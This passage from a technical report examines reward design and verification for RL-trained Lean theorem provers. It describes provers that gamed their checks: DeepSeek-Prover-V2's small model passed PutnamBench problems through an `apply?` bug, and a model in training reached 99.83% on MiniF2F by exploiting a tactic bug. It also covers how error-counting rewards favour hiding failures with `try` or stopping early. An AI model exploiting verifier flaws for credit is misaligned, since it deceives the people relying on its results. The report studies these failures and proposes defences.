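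The training data also affects how often a model uses a tactic. Macbeth points out that `polyrith`, a tactic for proving equations, replaces itself with the proof it finds, so its name may not appear in the training data. An unreachable `<;> assumption`, by contrast, stays in the file and becomes a training example for the next model.

Training on shorter proofs doesn't seem to make a prover worse. Gu and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of the same proofs: Goedel-Prover-V2's originals, which averaged 147 tokens, and shortened versions, which averaged 85. The model trained on the shorter proofs did about 2% better on MiniF2F. This suggests that the extra text is mostly unnecessary and picked up from training data, though the experiment didn't measure how often each model used chains or `try`.

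Reinforcement learning could then make an inherited habit more common. Lin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the score by 3 points with 32 samples but by only 0.4 with 3,200, which they take as a sign that the model's proofs had become less varied. When that happens, patterns that were already frequent can replace others, which would increase the use of `try` under any reward that didn't penalize it.

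Each of these causes can operate without a reward based on error messages, and they are enough to explain the accepted proofs. Without a controlled comparison, it would therefore be difficult to attribute any later increase in caught errors to such a reward.

### A comparison that would isolate error grading

Comparing a prover's proofs before and after reinforcement learning is a useful start. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) does this for Goedel-Prover-V2. For proofs that begin by splitting the goal in two, it counts how many tactics the model uses on each half. The same method could be used to count combinators instead.

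Suitable models are already public. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) studies DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 because its developers also released a version without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues released both their supervised model and their DPO model, so anyone could repeat the count of `try` using only failed attempts. But these comparisons would measure the overall effect of reinforcement learning or DPO and couldn't isolate the effect of using error messages in the reward.

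A researcher could isolate that effect by training copies of one model on the same problems and changing only whether the errors affect the reward. Kim and Yun have already trained two suitable models, their main version and the equal-penalty version, which ignores where the error is. Comparing the main version with the binary reward would isolate the effect less well, because the two differ in other ways too.

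The researcher would then have both models attempt the same unfamiliar theorems and examine the failed attempts. Counting `try`, `first` and `any_goals` in the text would be easy, but Lean would also have to record how many failures each combinator caught, since a `try` that never catches a failure hides nothing. These counts should be adjusted for the number of tactics, so that longer proofs don't appear to hide more. The experiment would also need several training runs for each reward, because two runs can differ in style by chance.

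No one appears to have published this comparison. Kim and Yun report success rates, proof length, rewards and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are), but not counts of individual tactics. Testing a model on MiniF2F with 32 samples per problem produces 7,808 attempts, so there would be plenty of text to analyse.

A reward based on the number of errors creates a much stronger incentive to hide them, so it would need its own test even if the two versions showed no difference.

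## When has a missing error message been taken for a proof?

Two provers in 2025 got credit for false proofs because the people running them relied on only part of Lean's output. In one case Lean had logged no error, and in the other it had logged one where the trainer didn't look. Both mistakes affected the pass/fail verdict, so a binary reward did not protect against them.

### The `apply?` bug

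DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. Ren and colleagues reported that the 671-billion-parameter version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, and that the seven-billion-parameter version solved 13 that the larger one had missed. The small model solved those 13 when it wrote proofs directly, without reasoning in English first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems this way but only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning helped it on every other benchmark. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, and they presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

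The next day, in the Lean community's chat thread about the model, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. This tactic, meant for interactive work, searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, Lean closes it with a placeholder so that the user doesn't get an unsolved-goals error while still working on it. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

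Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced why the warning was missing. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reduced the example to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` has no proof, and the `have` line doesn't help prove it, but that line does cause an error. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and `Type _` leaves the level unspecified. Lean later turns that level into a parameter, which isn't allowed because the theorem's statement doesn't have that parameter. `Cardinal.toNat` can leave a level unspecified in the same way.

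Lean's normal error recovery logs an error before it inserts a synthetic sorry. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` closed the goal with a synthetic sorry without logging an error first. Lean then found the universe error but suppressed the message because it contained a synthetic sorry, which should mean that the user has already seen the real problem. The suppressed error still stopped elaboration, so Lean never added the theorem to its environment (the record of definitions and theorems it has accepted) and never reached the step that warns about `sorry`.

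Both the open universe level and `apply?` were necessary to hide the failure. Without the open universe level, Lean 4.9.0 issued the usual warning, and with a plain `sorry` in place of `apply?`, it displayed the universe error.

The usual checks found nothing wrong. Zhu reported that the editor showed no errors or warnings and that a build set to fail on any warning succeeded. The program `lean4checker`, which rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, also reported no problem, because there was no stored proof to check. The fault appeared only when someone tried to use the theorem and Lean reported that the name `f` was unknown. Auguste Poiroux rechecked DeepSeek's published MiniF2F solutions in Lean 4.9.0 and at first found no issues, because that check relied on the same messages.

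### The corrected scores

Lean users identified three false proofs: the two Putnam proofs in the appendix and one of the 439 published MiniF2F solutions. Zhu couldn't run one of the Putnam proofs as printed, because its indentation was wrong, but judged that it used the same bug. The MiniF2F proof belonged to the validation set, so it didn't affect the main result of 88.9% on the test set. The other 438 solutions passed an axiom check.

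George Tsoukalas, who verifies results for PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 solutions with a stricter program, SafeVerify, and all of them passed. But two of the formal problem statements contained mistakes that made the problems much too easy. Correcting them lowered the score to 47 out of 657, so the drop was unrelated to `apply?`.

The bug affected the small model's extra solutions. According to August 2025 posts in the same thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in its revised paper that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The revision also lowers one category of the MiniF2F validation results from 18 out of 18 to 17.

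One participant suspected that the large model had used the bug too, because the table with the lowered figure lists the large model's results. But the first version of that table lists only two of the 222 validation solutions as sampled directly from the large model, both in a different category. The others came from an earlier stage of training, in which a seven-billion-parameter prover did much of the proving, so a small model may have written this proof as well.

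Training probably reinforced the trick. Ren and colleagues used a binary reward, so a false success counted as much as a real one. They also added accepted proofs to the data the model learned to imitate. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version, said that its checker relied on Lean's messages and that the new version's probably did too. Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous version's proofs. But nobody has published counts from training, and only one of the 439 MiniF2F solutions contains `apply?`.

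### Interface bugs and soundness bugs

Morrison classified the fault as a bad bug in Lean's user interface, not a soundness bug. A soundness bug would let the kernel accept a false theorem, which anyone could then use to prove other false theorems. Here the kernel never received the theorem. Morrison argued that any AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem it reports as proved is in the environment. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, replied that people wouldn't do this reliably unless Lean provided an easy tool for it.

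Soundness bugs do occur. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes one that would let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept any theorem. Another was discovered days later, after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean team's explanation that the disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. The team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Confirming that the theorem exists would not expose such a bug, because the kernel has accepted the theorem.

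Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the original form of the `apply?` bug when DeepSeek released its model. Zhu traced the fix to a change that moved the universe check to a later stage and let elaboration continue after an error. With that change, Lean added the theorem and issued the warning. Zhu also found a variant that still worked in the current version, with `apply?` inside the stated type of a definition. The developers fixed this variant within days, for version 4.20.0-rc3.

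Kim and Yun's study of tactic-level rewards used Lean 4.9.0-rc1, which is also older than the first fix. That alone is no reason to think the bug affected their results. For that to happen, their models would have had to combine `apply?` with an open universe level, and their checker would have had to fail to detect that the theorem was missing.

### A score of 99.83%

Gittis reported in *Potential tactic bug* (September 2025) that a model in training had reached 99.83% on MiniF2F, and that all of its proofs used the same trick. The example was a proof for a competition problem about complex numbers. The model ignored the problem and tried to prove `False`, from which anything follows. It reduced `False` to the claim 2 < 2, then split that claim into 2 < b and b ≤ 2, where b is an unknown number.

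No number satisfies both, but each is easy to prove separately. The tactic `bound`, which proves inequalities, closed the first goal by taking b to be 3 and proving that 2 is less than 3. The tactic `positivity`, which proves that expressions are positive or at least zero, closed the second by taking b to be 0 and proving that 0 is at most 2. Edward van de Meent suggested that `bound` had failed to record its value for b, so `positivity` could use a different one.

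When the kernel checked the assembled proof, it found the mismatch and rejected the proof. Lean logged the error but attached it to the theorem's name. The editor displayed "No Goals" after the last tactic, which was where Gittis had always looked to see whether a proof had worked.

A program that read the whole message log would have caught this fault, though not the one in DeepSeek's proofs. An empty list of goals means only that the tactics have nothing left to do. A buggy tactic can close a goal without proving it, and the kernel checks the result afterwards.

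The two bugs made failed proofs look finished, which no documented use of `try` can do. Normally, `try` changes how Lean describes a failed attempt but doesn't make it pass. Lean's documentation describes this behaviour, so upgrading Lean doesn't remove it.

### Checking the theorem instead of the messages

A pipeline can avoid both mistakes by examining the theorem Lean stored. It should confirm that the theorem exists, that its statement is the one the model had to prove, and that its proof uses no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

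The command `#print axioms` covers part of this by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which of the usual checks would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs. `#print axioms` would have exposed them, but through an error saying that the theorem didn't exist, rather than by listing the axiom behind `sorry` as it should have. Building the files or running `lean4checker` alone would not have exposed them.

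The command also had a bug at the time. In the thread about the model, users found that Lean 4.19.0 could report that a false theorem with a `sorry` in its proof "does not depend on any axioms" if the proof also contained a universe error. Lean did log the universe error, so a pipeline had to both run the command and read the log to guard against both bugs.

Neither check compares the theorem with the original problem. David Xu demonstrated the risk by redefining the square root notation to return its input unchanged, then proving that 2 equals its own square root. Lean accepted the proof, which used no suspicious axioms. SafeVerify rejected it because the theorem no longer had the required type.

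### Three strict checkers

Several programs now combine these checks. Rob Lewis's autograder, written to mark students' homework, was one of the first tried on DeepSeek's proofs. In Lean 4.9.0 it correctly reported that the declaration was missing. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a page in Lean's package index, the autograder now checks its results with Comparator, a stricter checker from Lean's developers.

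AXLE's `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator all compare the model's submission with a trusted version of the problem that has `sorry` in place of the proof. They differ mainly in how much of Lean they trust.

AXLE's `verify_proof` doesn't recheck proofs because it assumes that the kernel has already checked every theorem in the environment. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a submission could break this assumption by using Lean's programming features to insert a theorem directly.

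SafeVerify closes that gap by rerunning the stored proofs through the kernel. But it works on compiled files, and code in a submission can run while Lean compiles the submission. SafeVerify's page on Reservoir therefore suggests compiling in a sandbox, which limits what that code can do to the rest of the computer.

Comparator builds the submission in its own sandbox, exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The `--paranoid` option runs several independently written kernels to protect against a bug in any one of them.

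Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, timed all three on 1,000 requests from AXLE's own users, running four at a time on one machine.

| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects missing or altered theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects `sorry` and unlisted axioms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the kernel on the proof again | No | Yes | Yes, with several kernels if required |
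| Median time per request | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Requests per second | 0.43 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Verdict within 10 minutes | 100% | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter in training. Ren and colleagues generated 8,192 proofs in every training step, 32 for each of 256 problems. At the measured rates, one such machine would need about 5 hours to check one step's proofs with `verify_proof`, 21 hours with SafeVerify and three and a half days with Comparator. A developer would use many machines, but Comparator would still need about sixteen times as many as `verify_proof`.

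It would be faster to run `verify_proof` on everything and Comparator only on what `verify_proof` accepts. In the test, the two agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict. They accepted 58 of these, so the slower check would have been needed for about 6% of the sample. These requests came from ordinary use, and Xin and colleagues note that someone could deliberately write a proof that passes `verify_proof` and fails the others. A model under training could also produce one by chance, which is a good reason to keep the second check.

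SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on 7 of the 999 requests that it finished. In all seven, it rejected a proof that `verify_proof` and Comparator accepted. These proofs contained private helper theorems, whose internal names depend on the file they come from, and SafeVerify reported those names as missing. The agreement rate was 99.3% largely because most of the requests were failures that any checker would reject. SafeVerify rejected 12% of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, and in training those correct proofs would earn no reward.

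### Failed proofs after a strict check

All of these programs check whether a proof is valid. They don't measure how close a failed proof came to succeeding, so they can't correct a reward that grades failures by their error messages.

A strict checker would reject all four failed attempts at "A and B and C" in which `nlinarith` proved nothing. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documentation lists the errors the tool can add, and the relevant one is that the declaration is incomplete because it "uses 'sorry' or has errors". Every attempt would get that same message. But the tool returns Lean's own messages in a separate field, so a reward that counted the errors there would still score the chain with `try` highest.

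Strict checking can create a new problem for such a reward. The checker correctly marks a proof that consists only of `sorry` as a failure, but the proof has no errors to subtract, so it scores 0, higher than any failed attempt with an error. If the other three attempts in its group have three errors each, its advantage is +1.73. In versions of Lean with the fix, an unsuccessful `apply?` has the same effect because it also produces a warning instead of an error.

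A reward for Lean proofs therefore needs a rule for attempts that fail the strict check without a logged error, similar to Ma and colleagues' rule of giving zero to Dafny programs that didn't compile.

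## Should a pipeline penalise tactics that catch failure?

If a reward counts errors, a failed chain of tactics that uses `try` can outscore other failed attempts, even with a strict checker. A developer could subtract points for `try` and similar commands, but correct proofs also catch failures, and a model can keep an error out of the log without these commands. A developer might want the penalty under a binary reward too, because caught failures leave less information for repairing a proof and can make a finished proof harder to maintain.

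### What a repairing model loses

When a pipeline returns a failed proof to a model for correction, it has no error message for any failure that `try` caught.

In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) present APRIL, a dataset for training models to make such repairs. Failed proofs with known corrections are scarce, so they started from 39,492 proofs that Lean accepts and damaged them in four ways. They replaced the name of one theorem with that of a similar one, swapped up to three tactics for related ones (such as `nlinarith` for `linarith`), or had a language model rewrite either one line or the last part of the proof. They kept the 260,125 versions that failed. Each entry has the broken proof, Lean's error message, the line with the error, the goals at that point and the correct proof.

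They trained three models on this data and gave each model one attempt at each of 1,835 broken proofs it had not seen. The table gives the percentage repaired before and after training.

| Model | All | Swapped tactics | Swapped theorem | One line rewritten | Last part rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5 → 34.6 | 19.6 → 41.7 | 12.7 → 36.8 | 20.0 → 18.5 | 19.4 → 20.8 |
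| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1 → 31.9 | 17.3 → 38.9 | 7.9 → 34.1 | 14.5 → 18.5 | 13.9 → 14.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model | 1.1 → 27.4 | 1.8 → 39.7 | 0.5 → 26.8 | 2.5 → 16.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 |

The two provers improved greatly on swapped tactics and theorems but very little on text rewritten by a language model, which is probably closer to a prover's real mistakes. They may have learned partly to reverse the swaps rather than to interpret Lean's messages. These models also had to explain each error in English, and without that task they repaired slightly more, between 31.2% and 36.9%.

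APRIL can't show how much a missing error message hinders repair, because Wang and colleagues did not test a model without the messages and broke down their results by type of damage rather than type of message. They found that a separate model, DeepSeek, repaired 29% of proofs when given the trained Qwen model's explanations and 4% when given the untrained model's. A good diagnosis clearly helps, but the trained model's explanations may also have suggested the correction.

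Two other studies did remove the messages. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), the prover corrected its own proofs over several rounds, and its score on MiniF2F fell significantly when the developers left out Lean's specific error messages. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), Li and Li gave two models, with no further training, four attempts at each of a set of hard MiniF2F problems. The general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B solved 18 of 167 problems when it saw only its failed proof, and 40 when it also saw the error message for that proof. With an error message from another problem, it solved 26 or 27, depending on how Li and Li chose the message, so the content of the message mattered.

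Most of that gain came from 50 failed proofs written in Lean 3 syntax, where the error message usually named an identifier that Lean 4 doesn't recognise. The `try` tactic can hide messages of this kind. On the other 117 problems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

But neither model did better by repairing than by starting again. Qwen solved 45 problems when Li and Li asked it for a complete proof without showing it the failed one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 34 of 137 that way, compared with 12 when it was given its failed proof and the correct message. For models like these, a pipeline can discard the failed attempt, and then it doesn't matter if a tactic hid the error message.

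Models trained to repair proofs can lose more when tactics hide errors. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on a mixture of repairs and direct proofs. With 256 attempts per problem, split at random between new proofs and repairs, it solved 104 PutnamBench problems. The same prover trained only on direct proofs solved 44.

They also tested where to put the messages, using 477 MiniF2F problems and allowing one initial attempt and one repair. After two passes through the training data, a model given each message at the failing line solved 284 problems. A model given the same messages at the end of the proof solved 246, fewer than the 277 the original model solved with two independent attempts. Catching a failure has a similar drawback, because Lean then reports the remaining goals at the word `by`, which may be far from the tactic that failed.

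### What an unsolved-goals error contains

Less information is lost when the hidden message would have been "linarith failed". Suppose a proof ends with `<;> try nlinarith` and Lean prints three unsolved goals with their assumptions. A model repairing the proof can infer that `nlinarith` failed on all three.

The specific message wouldn't add much to an unsolved-goals error. *OProver* (Ma, Ma et al., 2026), which describes a prover that revises its proofs over several rounds, includes an example of a `linarith` error. After the line reporting the failure, the message lists the assumptions and the goal, much as an unsolved-goals error does. The goal is `False`, because `linarith` works by contradiction. The unsolved-goals error has the advantage of printing the original statement.

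The repairs are similar too. In *OProver*'s logs, the model typically responds to unsolved goals by adding intermediate facts or splitting into cases, and to failed automation by replacing the single call with explicit steps. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a repair prompt with an instruction to prove the remaining goals that Lean displays. For a type mismatch, however, the instruction is to compare the expected type with the actual one. The unsolved goals don't contain that comparison, so a `try` around a badly typed step removes information that the model would have to work out itself.

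The measured repair rates don't settle which message is more useful. On hard MiniF2F problems, the prover that Li and colleagues trained from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fixed 0.34% of unsolved-goals errors and 0.07% of `linarith` failures. The one they trained from a Kimina prover fixed fewer unsolved-goals errors (0.03%) than `linarith` failures (0.12%). Both fixed unknown-identifier errors more often, at 1.38% and 0.30%.

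*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used the APRIL-trained Qwen model to repair single tactics during proof search. The model fixed 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress, 5.4% of those with an unknown identifier, 1.8% of those with a type mismatch and 0.8% in a category that combined unsolved goals with timeouts. But a repair counted as successful whenever Lean accepted the new tactic, even if it didn't bring the proof closer to completion.

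All of these rates compare different failures. To measure how much harm hiding a failure does, a researcher would have to show a model the same failed attempt with and without `try`, and no one appears to have done so. Hiding a failure probably does the most harm when the model has written something incorrectly, such as a wrong name or type, and the least when an automatic tactic was too weak.

### Reading and maintenance

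Finished proofs also have to suit people. *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, Damiano Testa's PreCFSG guidelines for AI-written proofs, lists signs of machine-written code that a program could measure. Testa recommends at most one tactic per line, which Mathlib loosely enforces, and discourages nesting such as `exact by exact`. Testa also discourages long runs of `have` statements, favours tactics such as `refine` and `apply`, which work backwards from the goal, and suggests a penalty proportional to length, which might lead a model to divide a proof of several hundred lines into lemmas. Code with these features isn't necessarily bad, Testa cautions.

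The guidelines never mention `try` or `first`, and readability is only loosely related to catching failure. For example, `simp <;> linarith` breaks the rule of one tactic per line, although it passes every failure on. A line containing only `try simp` is easy to read, even though it catches any failure of `simp`.

The difficulty with `try simp` comes later, when a change to Mathlib breaks the call to `simp` and Lean reports no error on that line. The proof may then fail several lines further down, or pass with a line that no longer does anything. The maintainer has to find the cause without an error message at that line.

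This is a reason to clean up proofs that people will keep. It has little force for most training attempts, which no one will read or maintain. Accepted attempts are an intermediate case, because a developer may use them to train the next model.

### When catching failure is correct

Applying a theorem can leave one main goal and several side goals that follow from existing assumptions. Leutgeb (2023), in *Tactic combinator to affect all goals except first*, asked other Lean users how to run a second tactic on only the side goals. Leutgeb had been writing `t1 <;> try t2`, but this would also hide a failure on a side goal that `t2` was supposed to close.

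Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, confirmed that such a combinator was missing and admitted to writing `apply foo <;> try assumption` where a command that skipped the first goal "would be more accurate". Mario Carneiro pointed out that the exception isn't always the first goal, for example in an induction where nearly every case is trivial. The participants suggested several notations but didn't choose one.

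In Miller's example, `try` normally catches a failure on the main goal even when the proof is correct. Giving each side goal its own bullet would avoid the need for `try`, but it takes another line for each goal. A penalty on `try` would push a model towards that longer form, which is useful because Lean would report any side goal that didn't close.

A proof may also have to work after the library changes. `first | exact new_name | exact old_name` works whichever name Mathlib uses. Li and Li checked DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's proofs against a 2026 version of Mathlib, although its developers had evaluated it with a version from August 2024. In its failed attempts, 93% of the unknown identifiers were names from the older version that had changed in the newer one. `first` can't protect against every change, because it can't catch a parse error. A training pipeline normally uses one fixed version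 of Mathlib, so its models seldom need this protection.

Hedging matters more in training. A model that writes a whole proof before seeing Lean's output may be unable to predict which of two tactics will work. Suppose a proof has five goals, and each of two tactics closes any given goal with probability 40%, independently of everything else. If the model uses one tactic per goal, it completes the proof about 1% of the time. If it puts both tactics inside `first`, each goal closes with probability 64%, and the proof succeeds about 11% of the time.

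A group of 32 attempts would then contain at least one success 97% of the time instead of 28%. Real tactics often fail on the same goals, so the true gain is smaller. But `first` can still produce a success in some groups that would otherwise have none, which lets a binary reward use them.

A pipeline can also try alternative tactics itself, so that the model has less need to include them in its proof. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) has a separate module that tries a small set of automatic tactics and Lean's lemma search on easy goals. If this completes the proof, the system doesn't call a language model. When a proof fails, the system matches each error to the line that caused it, which works best if that line doesn't catch its own failures. With such a module, a penalty on `first` would put the model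 at less of a disadvantage.

Kim and Yun justify their first-error rule by assuming that a proof can't become valid once a tactic in it has failed. Marking a caught failure as the first error would also contradict this assumption. If a bare `nlinarith` fails, adding tactics after it can't remove the error, but after a failed `try nlinarith`, later tactics can still complete the proof.

### Accepted proofs and failed proofs

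A penalty has different effects on accepted and failed proofs, whichever commands it targets.

Penalising accepted proofs is risky because the group-relative advantage can enlarge a small penalty. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 each, and one of them loses 0.1 for a `try`. Their advantages are about +1.10 and +0.89, so training still encourages both. If all four succeed and one loses even 0.001, that proof's advantage is −1.73, so training discourages it although it is correct. The developer can avoid this by discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds, as Ji and colleagues do, provided the program identifies those groups before it subtracts the penalty.

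Under a binary reward, hiding an error in a failed proof doesn't increase the reward, so a penalty has no incentive to correct. It would instead create one, because if all four attempts fail and only one avoids `try`, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, however poor it is.

An error-graded reward favours hiding errors, but no fixed penalty removes the advantage, which grows with the number of errors hidden. If a reward subtracts 0.1 per error, a `try` that turns n errors into one improves the score by 0.1(n − 1), or 0.2 for three errors and 0.9 for ten. A penalty large enough to offset the gain for ten errors would make an attempt with a single harmless `try` score worse than an attempt with several real errors.

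The model also has a simpler way to avoid the errors. For the earlier theorem "A and B and C", it could write only this:

```lean
refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
```

Lean splits the goal into three and reports one unsolved-goals error, so the attempt scores −0.10. The chain with `try` gets the same score before any penalty, but this attempt contains no `try` to penalise. On a problem where `nlinarith` would have failed, leaving it out does not lower the model's score. Penalising `try` in failed attempts could therefore teach the model to stop early.

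### Four possible penalties

A developer could apply each of these penalties to accepted proofs, failed ones or both.

| Penalty on | Legitimate proofs it affects | A way around it | Effect on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word `try` | Those that handle side goals together | `first` with `skip` as the last alternative | Favours leaving the tactic out |
| Every failure-catching combinator | Also those that use loops or hedge between tactics | Automation that accepts partial progress | Favours leaving the tactic out |
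| No-op and unreachable tactics | Those with a hedge that turned out to be unnecessary | A true but useless `have` | Favours leaving out a tactic that may fail |
| Length | Those that need many steps, or that use bullets for clarity | Denser chains and stronger automation | Favours stopping early |

A pipeline could penalise the word `try` using a simple text search, but a model can write the equivalent `first | t | skip` instead. The penalty might still work until the model happens to produce that form. It would also discourage `apply foo <;> try assumption` in correct proofs, while missing the `try` that `rw` uses internally.

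Extending the penalty to every combinator that catches failure, including `first`, `repeat` and `any_goals`, closes that loophole. It also affects more proofs that are correct, including those with an ordinary `repeat` loop and, if the program expands each tactic, those with `rw`.

The list of commands would still be incomplete. In the thread that Massot started, Joachim Breitner mentioned `decreasing_tactic`, which Lean uses to show that a recursive function terminates. It tries several methods without using `first`, relying instead on `macro_rules`, which lets one command have several definitions. If they all fail, the user sees the error from only one of them. A model that can write text before the theorem could define such a command itself. The system in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* prevents this by inserting only the model's tactics into a fixed file. But the model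 could still use `simp` or `aesop`, which can leave a goal unfinished without raising an error.

A more precise penalty would count the failures that Lean actually catches, so that `try t` carries no penalty when `t` succeeds. This still can't separate hiding failure from legitimate use, since `apply foo <;> try assumption` catches a failure on the main goal when it works as intended.

A developer doesn't need to penalise `first` in accepted proofs. Miller remarked in Massot's thread that a completed proof wouldn't contain a `first` like the one in the example, because people use that kind of `first` to find out which tactic works. Before reusing a proof as training data, a pipeline can likewise replace the whole `first` with the alternative that succeeded.

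A penalty for no-op and unreachable tactics depends on what a tactic did, not on its name. A `try nlinarith` that fails on every goal changes nothing, so it counts as a no-op. In `apply foo <;> try assumption`, the `try` closes the side goals, so it does not count as one.

The main drawback of a penalty is that it would discourage hedges such as `ring_nf <;> simp`, where the `simp` may never run. A model may still hedge after receiving Lean's errors. For example, a proof that *OProver* revised after such errors contains `simp [hn1, hn2] <;> ring_nf <;> linarith`. A penalty could make the model drop a second tactic that other problems need.

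A model could get around the penalty by replacing a no-op with a useless fact such as `have : 0 = 0 := rfl`, which changes the list of assumptions. A program that also deletes unused facts would remove this line. The penalty makes less sense for failed attempts, because Lean skips the rest of a block after an uncaught error, and the skipped tactics would count as unreachable even if they were correct.

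A length penalty can reduce the use of `try`. In Goedel-Prover's DPO training, it cut the average use of `try` by about nine tenths, and the model solved only a few fewer problems. But the penalty discouraged all extra text, so this result doesn't show that a model will avoid `try` when `try` makes a proof shorter. For the same three goals, `<;> try nlinarith` is shorter than three bullets, so a length penalty would favour the version that hides the errors. The tactic-count bonus that Ji and colleagues tested doesn't settle the question, because as printed it favours longer proofs.

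How the program measures length also matters. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes training for Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of security protocols. Following AlphaProof, it charges a cost of 1 for every proof step and adds three further penalties:

$$R = -(1 + \beta b + \alpha t + \tau h).$$

Here b is a penalty for steps that increase the number of available proof methods, t for slow steps and h for timeouts. The other symbols are weights. Each step is an operation that Tamarin carries out, so changing the layout doesn't change the number of steps. But in a Lean proof, a model can put several tactics in one chain or replace them with one slow call to `aesop`. A penalty on line count would encourage the dense style that PreCFSG advises against. Counting tokens avoids that problem but still favours the chain over the bullets.

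The arguments support penalising only no-op and unreachable tactics in accepted proofs, where deleting the tactic can confirm that it was unnecessary. The penalty should be small, and it shouldn't apply in groups where every attempt succeeds. For preparing training data, deleting those tactics is simpler than penalising them, and the model keeps full credit for the proof. A developer who also wants readable proofs could add a mild length penalty to accepted ones and check that the success rate doesn't fall.

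None of the four penalties is a good choice for failed attempts. A binary reward doesn't need one, and an error-graded reward would still favour the attempt that leaves out the difficult tactics. To remove that advantage, the developer has to change how the reward scores the remaining goals.

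## How can a pipeline normalise attempts so that hiding an error gains nothing?

Normalisation gives equivalent attempts the same score however the model wrote them. In the "A and B and C" example, `nlinarith` can't prove any of the three parts, so the bullets, the plain chain, the chain with `try` and the separate `have` statements all fail on the same inequalities. A reward based on the number of errors still scored the chain with `try` higher, at −0.10 against −0.30. A normalised reward would score all four the same, along with a fifth attempt that stops after `refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩` and never calls `nlinarith`.

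A pipeline could rewrite attempts into a standard form before counting errors, make Lean record the failures it catches, or ignore error messages and score the goals that remain. No published prover appears to have trained on rewritten attempts or recorded failures, so a pipeline using either of the first two methods would have to adapt tools that serve other purposes.

### Rewriting attempts into a standard form

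A rewriting program could use these rules:

- If an alternative in `first` succeeded, replace the whole `first` with that alternative.
- Replace `try t` with `t` and run Lean again, so that any error from `t` reaches the log.
- Replace a chain `t1 <;> t2` with `t1` and then one bullet containing `t2` for each goal.
- Delete tactics that changed nothing or never ran.

The program has to unwrap `try` before it makes the deletions. A `try nlinarith` that fails on every goal changes nothing, so a program that started with the deletions would remove it, along with the evidence that it failed. Only the `refine` line would be left, with one unsolved-goals error, and the attempt would keep its advantage.

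Applied in that order, the rules turn both chains into the bulleted version. The separate `have` statements keep their layout but now produce three `nlinarith` errors, so counting errors gives all four attempts −0.30. The attempt that stops after `refine` contains nothing to unwrap, so it still scores −0.10.

### How the linters decide

Lean already has linters that can find the dead tactics the program needs to delete. Lean's documentation describes one that collects every tactic in the source text, searches the info trees for the ones Lean ran, and warns that the rest are unreachable. In `trivial <;> done`, for example, it reports `done`. According to the documentation, unreachable tactics often come from `simp <;> tac`, where a newer `simp` closes a goal that once needed `tac`.

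Another linter, described in Mathlib's *The unused tactic linter*, compares the goals before and after each tactic and warns if they are identical. It exempts tactics that print information, check an assertion, select a goal or control other tactics. It also doesn't check inside `t <;> [t1, t2, t3]`, a form that gives each goal its own tactic, so a model could hide no-op tactics there. A linter in Batteries, a library that supplements Lean's own, reports a `<;>` that a plain semicolon could replace because there is only one goal.

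Testa (2024), in *pointless tactic linter*, introduced the check for tactics that have no effect and found some in more than 100 Mathlib files. Mario Carneiro advised that a linter should warn only when it can suggest better text. A program can delete a useless tactic from a sequence that contains others, but can only replace it with `skip` where Lean's grammar requires a tactic. Testa also made the linter flag `done`, which a model could otherwise add to any correct proof without penalty. In an early benchmark, the linter slowed Mathlib's build by 8.5%.

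The same linter exposed the failed tactics in Testa's `first | rfl | aesop | sorry`, from Massot's thread. It lists all the tactics in the text, then removes those that changed a goal, so a tactic that failed stays on the list. The final `sorry` closes the goal, so the proof has a warning but no error. The trick probably needs the `sorry` because versions of the linter from that time seem to have skipped proofs with errors.

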